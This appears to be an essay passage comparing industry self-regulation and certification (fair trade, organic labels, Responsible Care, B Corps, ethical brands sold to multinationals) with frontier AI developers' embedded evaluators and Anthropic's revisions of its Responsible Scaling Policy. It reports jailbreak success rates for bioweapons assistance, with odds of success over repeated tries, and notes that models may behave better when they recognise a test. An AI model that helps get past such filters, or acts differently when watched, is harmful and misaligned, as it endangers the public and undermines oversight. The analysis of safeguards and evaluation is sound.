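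Gray Swan tries to trick models into helping with biological weapons and measures how often a single attempt gets past the safeguards. The rate was 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries with Astra or 11 with Neon. In reality, the developer might block the account first, or the attacker might get better with practice.

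Testing a developer's public model covers only a small part of public safety. Nobody can tell from outside whether the developer protects its models from theft, or whether it stopped a training run when something looked wrong. The test may also miss what the developer does with more capable models it hasn't released.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo Research wants to sell or supply evaluation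 from inside the company, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument seems right to me.

### METR moves into Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has access like an employee's. The team works in Anthropic's offices, uses company equipment, has access to internal tools, and will publish the results of its risk assessments.

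Embedding evaluators inside a frontier developer gives them better access than any other check. They can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about releasing it and question the staff. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But it can require METR to black out certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a full account of how to get round a bioweapons filter would help people who want to make such weapons. But readers of a redacted report have to trust that Anthropic removed only what was dangerous or commercially sensitive.

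Anthropic chose its own evaluator, much as firms in Gujarat chose their auditors before the reform. It invited METR and could ask it to leave. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

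METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) says that one evaluator who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic before the share sale was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time.

This didn't count as employment under AEF-1, a standard that an association of AI evaluators wrote for its own field. AEF-1 covers evaluators' employment by the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman complains that it omits job offers and recent jobs, whereas the journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous four years. An evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic has much the same reason to be lenient as a garage that hopes for repair work.

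Evaluators' financial independence is harder to secure. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled system for paying them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture will also evaluate Anthropic's models. For Anthropic, that minimum averages $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3 percent of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that frontier models were too dangerous to use would hurt its own business.

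Charities have this problem too. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit evaluator got 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. The donors attached no conditions, and Transluce has done no paid evaluations. Still, an evaluator that lost 38 percent of its income would probably have to lay people off. Transluce deserves credit for publishing these figures, which most buyers wouldn't have thought to ask for.

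A bad result also has weaker consequences than it did in Gujarat, where a regulator was prepared to act on the auditors' readings. METR can publish a damning report, but Anthropic's customers, staff and shareholders decide what happens next, unless Anthropic has promised in advance to stop.

### The dispute at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-level access as well. In November OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the access appears much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

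The visits are short. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. That right helps buyers because a developer will find it much harder to pass off a narrow check as a thorough one if the evaluator can say "we weren't allowed to look at this."

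Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

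The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information was shared. A company may have good reason to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, even when the recipient is a respectable evaluator. OpenAI evidently didn't object to all contact with METR, because it named METR as one of its embedded evaluators five weeks later. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who knows about a broken promise may now hesitate to tell METR. Problems would then take longer to come out, and in the reputation model, slower detection makes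 cheating more profitable.

### How much a buyer can believe

Buyers can now check some claims about a model's behavior independently of its developer. Gray Swan published Neon's cheating rate within two weeks of the model's release. An insurer could compare that rate with other models' rates and run its own trial before signing a contract. It would mostly learn about risks to itself, though the bioweapons tests would also give it a little information about risks to everyone else.

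Claims about a developer's conduct are harder to believe. If Anthropic says it delayed a training run to improve security, METR can find out whether it did the security work, and a published confirmation from METR would be much better evidence than a press release. I would believe METR about what it has examined, but I would be less confident that it had seen everything important, or that it would be as blunt about a company that could end the arrangement as about one that couldn't.

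In the invented example where precautions cost $4 per customer, the premium the developer needs to stay honest would fall to $4.80 if an embedded evaluator had a 50% chance each year of exposing secret cutbacks. Customers might well pay that much if they knew about the evaluator and cared what it found.

Developers could make the check more believable by copying the Gujarat reform, which would mean paying into a common fund, letting someone else assign the evaluators, and having a second team repeat a sample of the work. Finding enough teams would be difficult. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while one AI evaluator, METR, already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

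## How certified standards are weakened and certified firms are sold

Even an honest auditor can only check a company against the current standard, which may have become easier to meet since customers first heard of it. The organisation that owns a label sometimes relaxes the rules to bring in more producers. An industry association may keep strict rules but let its members ignore them. Founders whose company met a high standard may also sell the company to a buyer with other priorities.

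### Fair trade admits the plantations

In September 2011, Fair Trade USA and Fairtrade International announced that they would split at the end of the year. Their joint statement, reprinted in Fair Jewelry Action's *Fair Trade USA Leaves The International FLO Network*, refers to "different perspectives", but the Center for Global Development (2011) identified Fair Trade USA's plan to certify coffee plantations as the main issue.

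Fair Trade USA aimed to double American sales by 2015, and Supermarket News reported that fair trade was growing fastest in mainstream supermarkets, at 17.1 percent. Supermarket chains need large, regular deliveries, which a plantation can probably supply more easily than several cooperatives can.

In a statement excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Fair Trade USA*, the organization also complained, reasonably, that fair trade principles applied differently to coffee than to bananas and tea. Large tea estates that supplied brands such as Twinings already qualified, according to World Tea News' *Fair Trade USA Splits with FLO*, so the label could cover hired tea pickers but not hired coffee pickers. The old rule hadn't obviously helped the poorest people in the coffee business, since unskilled workers in Costa Rica gained nothing measurable from certification.

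Organisations of small producers were furious anyway. One called the certification of big plantations "contrary to the founding principles of fair trade". Its president, Merling Preza, agreed that workers' rights had to be defended, but thought governments and the International Labour Organization should do it. An alliance of producer networks complained that nobody had consulted it.

The cooperatives had money at stake too, because they were already selling only a minority of their certified coffee at fair trade prices. Suppose, with invented figures, that they certify 100 million pounds a year and sell 25 million of it as fair trade. Admitting plantations doubles fair trade sales to 50 million pounds but adds 200 million pounds of certified coffee. If everyone sells the same share as fair trade, that share falls from 25 to about 17 percent. With a premium of 20 cents a pound, each certified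 pound then earns an average of 3.3 cents extra instead of 5. Certification costs about 3 cents a pound, so the original members' net gain falls from about 2 cents a pound to about 0.3.

A label owner and its members can sincerely disagree about growth. *Where now fair trade* (2013) reports strong evidence that fair trade succeeded economically because of its market-oriented approach. It also reports warnings from many writers that getting closer to mainstream business risked diluting fair trade.

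Small producers responded by setting up a label of their own. Jaffee and Howard's *Who's The Fairest of Them All?* describes this label, the Small Producer Symbol, which was created by the Latin American and Caribbean assembly of fair trade producers. Its owners have little reason to admit plantations. But shoppers who want the old rule now have to know which of several fair trade labels to look for, and most are unlikely to take the time to find out.

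### What the organic rules leave out

A similar argument took place in organic farming, where the government controlled the label. By 2002, a national standard had replaced differing state and regional rules in the United States. According to Howard, many analysts predicted that this would draw larger companies into a fast-growing and very profitable business.

One of those critics, the geographer Julie Guthman, studied organic growers in California and argued that the rules had come to define organic farming mainly by which inputs a farmer could use. A big grower could therefore replace a banned pesticide with a permitted one and otherwise farm much as before, with the same hired labour and single-crop fields.

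Companies also had an interest in which inputs the rules permitted. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had wrongly allowed synthetic ingredients in processed foods labelled organic. Congress changed the law later that year so that manufacturers could keep using approved synthetic ingredients. Jaffee and Howard (2010), in *Corporate Cooptation of Organic and Fair Trade Standards*, treat organic food and fair trade as two cases of large companies defusing a threat to their profit margins and usual ways of producing.

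"Cooptation" may be too strong a word for some of this. Someone who buys organic food to keep pesticides off the land gets what she paid for from a 5,000-acre farm, and probably gets more of it because big farms make organic food cheaper. Buying from that farm doesn't help people who want to support small farms. Many early supporters of the written standard assumed it required farms to be small, but it never did.

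Once US law defined "organic", no American certifier could break away and sell a weaker version under the same word, as Fair Trade USA did with "fair trade". A frontier developer's safety framework lacks even that protection, because the company that has to meet the requirements also writes them.

### The chemical industry's shared name

After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Over the 1980s, the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

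*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme with many rules and hardly any enforcement. A member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste without saying by how much, so a programme to save office paper might have counted. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

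To see what the programme achieved, King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that factories had to file with the government. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

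Firms with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large firms and firms with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

The last result is uncertain. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms. However, that test relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of these, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox are fairly confident that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress, but less confident that it slowed them down.

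The industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among firms that weren't members of Responsible Care. King and Lenox tentatively suggest that this may be because outsiders focused on non-members. If so, a dirty firm could join the program to attract less attention.

King and Lenox saw no sign of clean chemical companies leaving their industry's scheme, whereas honest sellers leave Akerlof's used-car market because they can't get a fair price. The industry's reputation may be worth so much to a company as large as Du Pont that tolerating free riders is better than leaving. A weak scheme can therefore keep respectable members for years, which makes its weakness harder for outsiders to notice.

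### Fewer accidents, more pollution

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so members' plants were between three and four years behind. To account for dirtier firms choosing to join, the study used factors that affected whether a firm joined but shouldn't have directly affected its later pollution, such as whether it had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

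However, in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same researchers estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. A second method, which only matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that would have saved $180 million a year.

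The programme made plants safer but dirtier, most likely because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and may kill its staff, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the toxic emissions. A company that learned from a fellow member how to prevent explosions had a strong reason to use the advice. If that's right, an industry club can spread precautions that members would like to take anyway, but does little for precautions that mainly benefit outsiders. Similarly, AI developers could probably teach one another a lot about making agents reliable, but a club would probably do little to spread screening for bioweapons work, which mainly protects outsiders.

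The association eventually made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents either.

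This is disappointing, given that better audits reduced pollution in Gujarat. But the auditors there measured the factories' pollution, and a regulator could close the factories. If a code requires only a waste-reduction programme, an inspector can confirm that the company has one without learning whether waste has fallen.

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry club that worked. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. It could pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and did so twice, once leading to a government-ordered shutdown. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who thought the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents and described the regulator as a "gorilla in the closet". There were also few nuclear operators, and regulation shielded them from much competition. There are even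 fewer frontier AI developers, but nothing shields them from competition.

### Twenty-six years of Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company, Ben & Jerry's, in 1978 and became as well known for their political causes as for their flavours. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the business in 2000, the merger agreement gave Ben & Jerry's unusual freedoms, including an independent board and the right to continue its social mission and charitable work.

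The arrangement lasted about two decades. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), relations soured in 2021 after Ben & Jerry's decided to withdraw its products from the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors accused Unilever in court of censoring the company's statements on Gaza and President Trump, and of removing a chief executive who supported its activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

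In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Anuradha Mittal, who chaired Ben & Jerry's independent board, lost that position the same month. She is suing both companies for defamation, alleging that they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Magnum says she was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", as reported in Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

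In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of another. He read the merger agreement as giving neither the independent directors nor the company's charitable foundation the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, even over who sits on the board. The directors can still challenge new eligibility rules for board members, and they can sue on their own behalf over payments they say Unilever missed.

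Within a week, Ben & Jerry's had named three new directors to the independent board and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen says the company added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson says the merger agreement called for good governance and the appointments provide it (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*). The foundation says it will close by the end of the year because Magnum cut its funding. Magnum disputes this, and said in July that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

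The details are disputed, but the founders negotiated about as much protection as a seller ever gets. Twenty-six years later, their allies are arguing over whether they are even allowed to go to court.

Ben & Jerry's customers don't seem to mind. In June, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported Cohen's accusation that Magnum was ruining the brand's future by stopping it from criticising Trump. But *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's* (Brady, 2026) reported that sales grew by more than 9 percent in the third quarter, and the brand takes in over $1 billion a year. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers abandon a firm that cheats them. Perhaps most of these customers don't feel cheated, or perhaps they never bought the ice cream for the brand's activism.

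The brand hasn't dropped all its causes. Its chief executive, Jochanan Senf, still talks about fair trade sugar and chocolate, refugee support in Britain and making farmers measurably better off. He says the company can pursue its social mission under its present owner. The fiercest disputes have been about political statements, which cost almost nothing to make but can drive away customers and annoy governments.

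### Other sales, and a stock market listing

A bad experience with a sale led to the best-known certificate for ethical companies. Brown, in *Acquisitions*, tells how Jay Coen Gilbert and Bart Houlahan sold their basketball clothing company, AND1, in 2005. It had given 5 percent of its profits to local charities and had a code of conduct for its suppliers' factories, and the two watched these practices quickly fall away under the new owner. They went on to help found B Lab, the nonprofit that certifies companies as B Corps for their treatment of workers, communities and the environment. (A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic need not hold this certificate.)

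B Lab makes certified companies change their legal documents so that directors must consider everyone the business affects. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, found this harder once it had outside shareholders. It became a B Corp in 2012 and sold shares to the public in 2015. Investors then pressed for lower costs and faster growth, and in 2017 the board replaced the chief executive and cut staff. Etsy would have had to convert to a benefit corporation to keep its certificate, but it decided not to and let the certificate lapse. The change in shareholders was enough to end Etsy's certification, even though nobody had bought the company.

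L'Oréal bought The Body Shop, a cosmetics chain known for its campaigns against animal testing, in 2006. According to IESE Insight, L'Oréal used the chain's ethical credibility mainly for public campaigns rather than in its own operations, and the association with L'Oréal weakened The Body Shop's brand. The Body Shop's British business went into administration in 2024, but by then the chain had had two more owners and faced heavy competition, so the failure is weak evidence about the effect of L'Oréal's ownership.

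IESE Insight contrasts this with Colgate's purchase of Tom's of Maine, a natural toothpaste maker, which Colgate used to expand in natural products. It treats the purchase as a classic case of a buyer adopting only the responsible practices that make money. A buyer of a careful AI developer would probably behave similarly, keeping the work that makes models reliable for customers and scrutinizing the rest.

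### What happens after a typical acquisition

Famous failures are a poor guide to what usually happens, because a brand that keeps its principles under a new owner doesn't make the news. Brown mentions JoJo Maman Bébé, a children's clothing company that was already a B Corp when the retailer Next bought it in 2022, and Innocent Drinks, which became a B Corp in 2018, five years after Coca-Cola bought it. But Brown works for B Lab's British branch, which has an incentive to highlight successes.

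*The Surprisingly Successful Marriages of Multinationals and Social Brands* (2013) describes work by James Austin and Herman Leonard of Harvard Business School, who concluded that multinationals' acquisitions of social brands can be good for both business and society. But the timing of an assessment matters. In 2013, Ben & Jerry's independent board had lasted 13 years after the company's sale, and the trouble did not begin until 2021.

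The largest body of evidence concerns acquisitions in general rather than acquisitions of ethical brands. Gartenberg and Yiu (2021), in *Corporate Purpose and Acquisitions*, used surveys of employees at 1,058 companies about how meaningful they found their work. In the three years after a company made an acquisition, its employees' sense of purpose was about 10 percent weaker than at companies that hadn't made one, after allowing for its earlier strength. But in about 35 percent of cases it was stronger. It tended to be weaker when management had explained the deal vaguely, or when the buyer had gone outside the industries that similar firms usually bought from.

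These are correlations, and a company in trouble might both buy other firms and have gloomy staff. The surveys also measure how employees feel rather than what the company does, which is what matters to a charity or a coffee grower. Still, roughly a third of the deals go well, which doesn't suggest that a sale always ruins a company's principles. There seems to be no comparable study of ethical brands' suppliers, wages or donations before and after a sale, so nobody can say how often other sales turn out like Ben & Jerry's.

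### Companies that held out

In 2022 the Chouinard family, who owned all of Patagonia, gave the company away. The voting shares, 2 percent of the total, went to a trust created to protect the company's values. The other 98 percent went to a nonprofit that spends the dividends, which the family expected to be about $100 million a year, on environmental causes. No family member can now get rich by selling Patagonia, and a hostile buyer can't acquire voting shares on the stock market because none are traded there.

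Dr. Bronner's, a family-owned soap company, resisted by leaving a label rather than changing its ownership. In February 2025 it announced that it would drop its B Corp certificate, objecting that B Lab had certified parts of multinationals, including Unilever's Australian business and Nespresso, without demanding enough of their supply chains. Sustainable Brands had already reported complaints that B Lab was abandoning its mission by certifying multinationals. Dr. Bronner's preferred having no B Corp certificate to sharing one with companies it considered much less strict. It was able to leave because customers already knew its name, and it kept its organic and fair trade certificates.

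Two months later B Lab published stricter standards. The old ones required 80 points out of roughly 200, and a high score for treatment of workers could offset a poor environmental record. The new ones set minimum requirements in each of seven areas, including climate, human rights and fair work. B Lab had been working on them for years, so Dr. Bronner's departure can't have been the cause, though similar complaints probably helped. Companies move to the new standards as their certificates come up for renewal, and it's too early to tell whether B Lab will turn away a large company that falls short. If it does, it will lose the fees that company pays for certification.

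Patagonia and Dr. Bronner's made money, had no outside investors waiting to sell their shares, and had brands strong enough to sell without anyone else's label. Most companies lack these advantages. B Lab has no shareholders. In all three cases, the people deciding could accept slower growth without losing their jobs or their company.

### Who is able to say no

Family ownership is a weak safeguard by itself because it works only as long as the family wants it to. AND1's founders were committed too, until they sold the company. A trust like Patagonia's lasts longer because the people who would profit from a sale don't control the decision.

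A company can also give an outsider a veto. The chocolate maker Tony's Chocolonely has created a "golden share" whose holder can block any legal change to the definition of its mission. But this protects only the wording, so a future manager could pay cocoa farmers less without changing it.

A seller who wants to protect a company's mission can negotiate terms before the sale. ECGI's *Can purpose survive the buyer in M&A?* recommends keeping the company as a separate entity, retaining its leaders and writing its social objectives into the bylaws. Ben & Jerry's had an independent board and a written agreement, which seem to have helped for a long time. But Castel found that the independent directors mostly lacked the right to enforce the agreement. Similarly, only shareholders, and not the people meant to benefit, can usually sue the directors of an American public benefit corporation for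 neglecting its stated purpose.

According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King similarly concluded that effective industry schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, together with impartial checks. Responsible Care added outside certifiers in 2005, but they made no measurable difference, so inspection without a credible penalty may achieve little.

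Independence from investors is the hardest of these protections for a frontier developer to copy. Any company can set up a trust or issue a golden share, and Anthropic already has a trust. But Patagonia could give its shares away because it didn't need to sell them. Frontier developers other than Google DeepMind, whose parent company can fund it from advertising profits, have to keep raising money on a scale that no clothing or soap company needed. Their investors may eventually want a say in how much caution they fund.

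## How AI developers' safety commitments have changed under competition

Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, so competition can change both the rules and how carefully developers follow them. Anthropic's framework is the easiest to trace because the company has published nine versions in three years and explained most of the changes.

### The promise of 2023

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, AI models were mostly chatbots. Nobody knew what later models would be able to do, so Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model could do certain dangerous things. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, came to require filters that stop people with fairly modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons, plus better protection against theft of the model's weights,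 the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because, as Anthropic (2026) later explained, it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

Anthropic also committed to pausing both development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. If a half-trained model proved good at helping students make a pathogen and the filters didn't work yet, Anthropic would have had to stop training it, even if OpenAI was about to release a similar model. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" such models without adequate safeguards.

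Anthropic's safety commitments included an exception for rivals' behavior, which it widened over time. In 2023 it said it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it said it might lower its required safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

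### Amendments before the rewrite

Anthropic found some of the original rules awkward to follow. In October 2024 it admitted that its latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged that neither lapse had made its models noticeably less safe, and it extended the deadline to six months. That was a large change for such a minor delay, but Anthropic said that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests.

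Other changes came just before a requirement fell due. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In March 2025 it dropped that promise, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. Two months later it activated ASL-3 for the first time, at which point the old promise would have required it to publish its tests for ASL-4. That same month, it excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. It argued that the main danger at this level was many people getting around the filters, which doesn't require stealing the model.

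These amendments are weak evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic gave technical reasons for them, some of which seem good, and in March 2025 it also added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs. But the amendments show that a company that writes its own rules can relax one shortly before it would have to comply.

### What version 3.0 took out and put in

Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. In the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers do. It now separates the safeguards it plans to implement regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should implement, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

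Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the industry differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic plans to log all of its critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, fund ambitious security research, and test its models' behavior systematically. Its recommendation for the industry is much harder to meet, because developers would have to be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic's plans for itself mostly list activities rather than results, a weakness shared by the chemical industry's Responsible Care program.

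Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers models powerful enough to speed up AI research dramatically and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions.

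If Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because its rivals' models pose the danger anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

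Finally, Anthropic began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it explicitly says are not hard commitments. It has met several of them, including one to launch some unconventional security projects, which it had done by April. A more demanding goal was to develop an internal method for getting past its own weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for trying. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished this in October, almost three months early. A developer can evidently work hard towards a goal that doesn't bind it, but missing either goal would not have obliged Anthropic to hold back a model.

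### When Anthropic still promises to wait

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic promises to delay its most powerful models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model, or close to having one, has contained that risk, it will wait until it has matched their precautions.

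Anthropic makes a weaker promise about precautions that a rival has already taken. If a rival's precaution is clearly better than Anthropic's version and would be no more of a burden for Anthropic than it was for the rival, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it. It doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime.

None of this obliges Anthropic to wait when a careless competitor is close behind, which is roughly the situation it describes today. The leading American companies are so close together that clear evidence that nobody else is near will be rare. A single careless competitor also cancels the promise to match careful ones. Suppose Anthropic has five relevant competitors and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being able to show that it is careful. The chance that all five can is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

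Anthropic has therefore promised to wait when waiting would put it at little disadvantage, either because no rival is close enough to overtake it or because every other developer is accepting the same burdens. It has left open whether it would wait when a careless rival could take its customers.

### What later versions changed

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In February, that phrase meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under Anthropic's current, more precise definition, a model qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has at least roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation,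 and seems likely to accelerate further.

The July version settles a case that the February wording left open, in which AI's contribution to research only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress has been multiplying effective computing power by 9 each year. Doubling that rate would fit two years' progress into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Now suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly factor to 3, but AI systems doing research bring it back up to 9. They have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without them, since 3 × 3 = 9. But overall progress is no faster than before, so Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the start of runaway acceleration, not a steady trend. This is defensible, but it means AI could be doing a very large share of the research before either promise to delay applied.

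The definitions may already matter in practice. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), published the day Anthropic's shares began trading, cited a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its safety policy.

Version 3.3 made the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons broader in one way and narrower in another. The February threshold covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new threshold requires only damage comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists from design to deployment. A model that gave a team useful but partial help might have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one.

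Some other changes strengthened oversight. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. But in July it stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. At least 200 employees now get the full text, and the rest get a version with minimal cuts. Some secrecy is reasonable with so many staff, but fewer people can now notice a problem and report it.

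In April Anthropic also added that it might pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. It said this had been true all along. The training delay it announced in November seems to be an example. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no incident had triggered it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

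### Does a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that one developer can't make AI safe by stopping. It argued that if it paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic called this a "collective action problem". Shleifer's manufacturers, who hire children because their competitors do, could have given the same explanation.

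A lone pause does leave most of the danger in place, but that doesn't show that pausing makes things worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that four rivals each have a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic has a 1 percent chance. These add up to about 13 percent, or about 12 percent if Anthropic stops. Stopping is harmful only if it raises the rivals' risks by an average of more than a quarter of a percentage point each.

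If Anthropic left the race, its rivals might become more dangerous. They might lose research they would have copied, and Anthropic's customers would give them more money to train larger models. But Anthropic's presence may also make rivals more dangerous, because they rush to keep up. If the rush adds a quarter of a point to each rival's risk, Anthropic's leaving would lower the total by 2 points instead of 1. Nobody has measured either effect, so the case for staying depends largely on how much good one thinks Anthropic does in the race.

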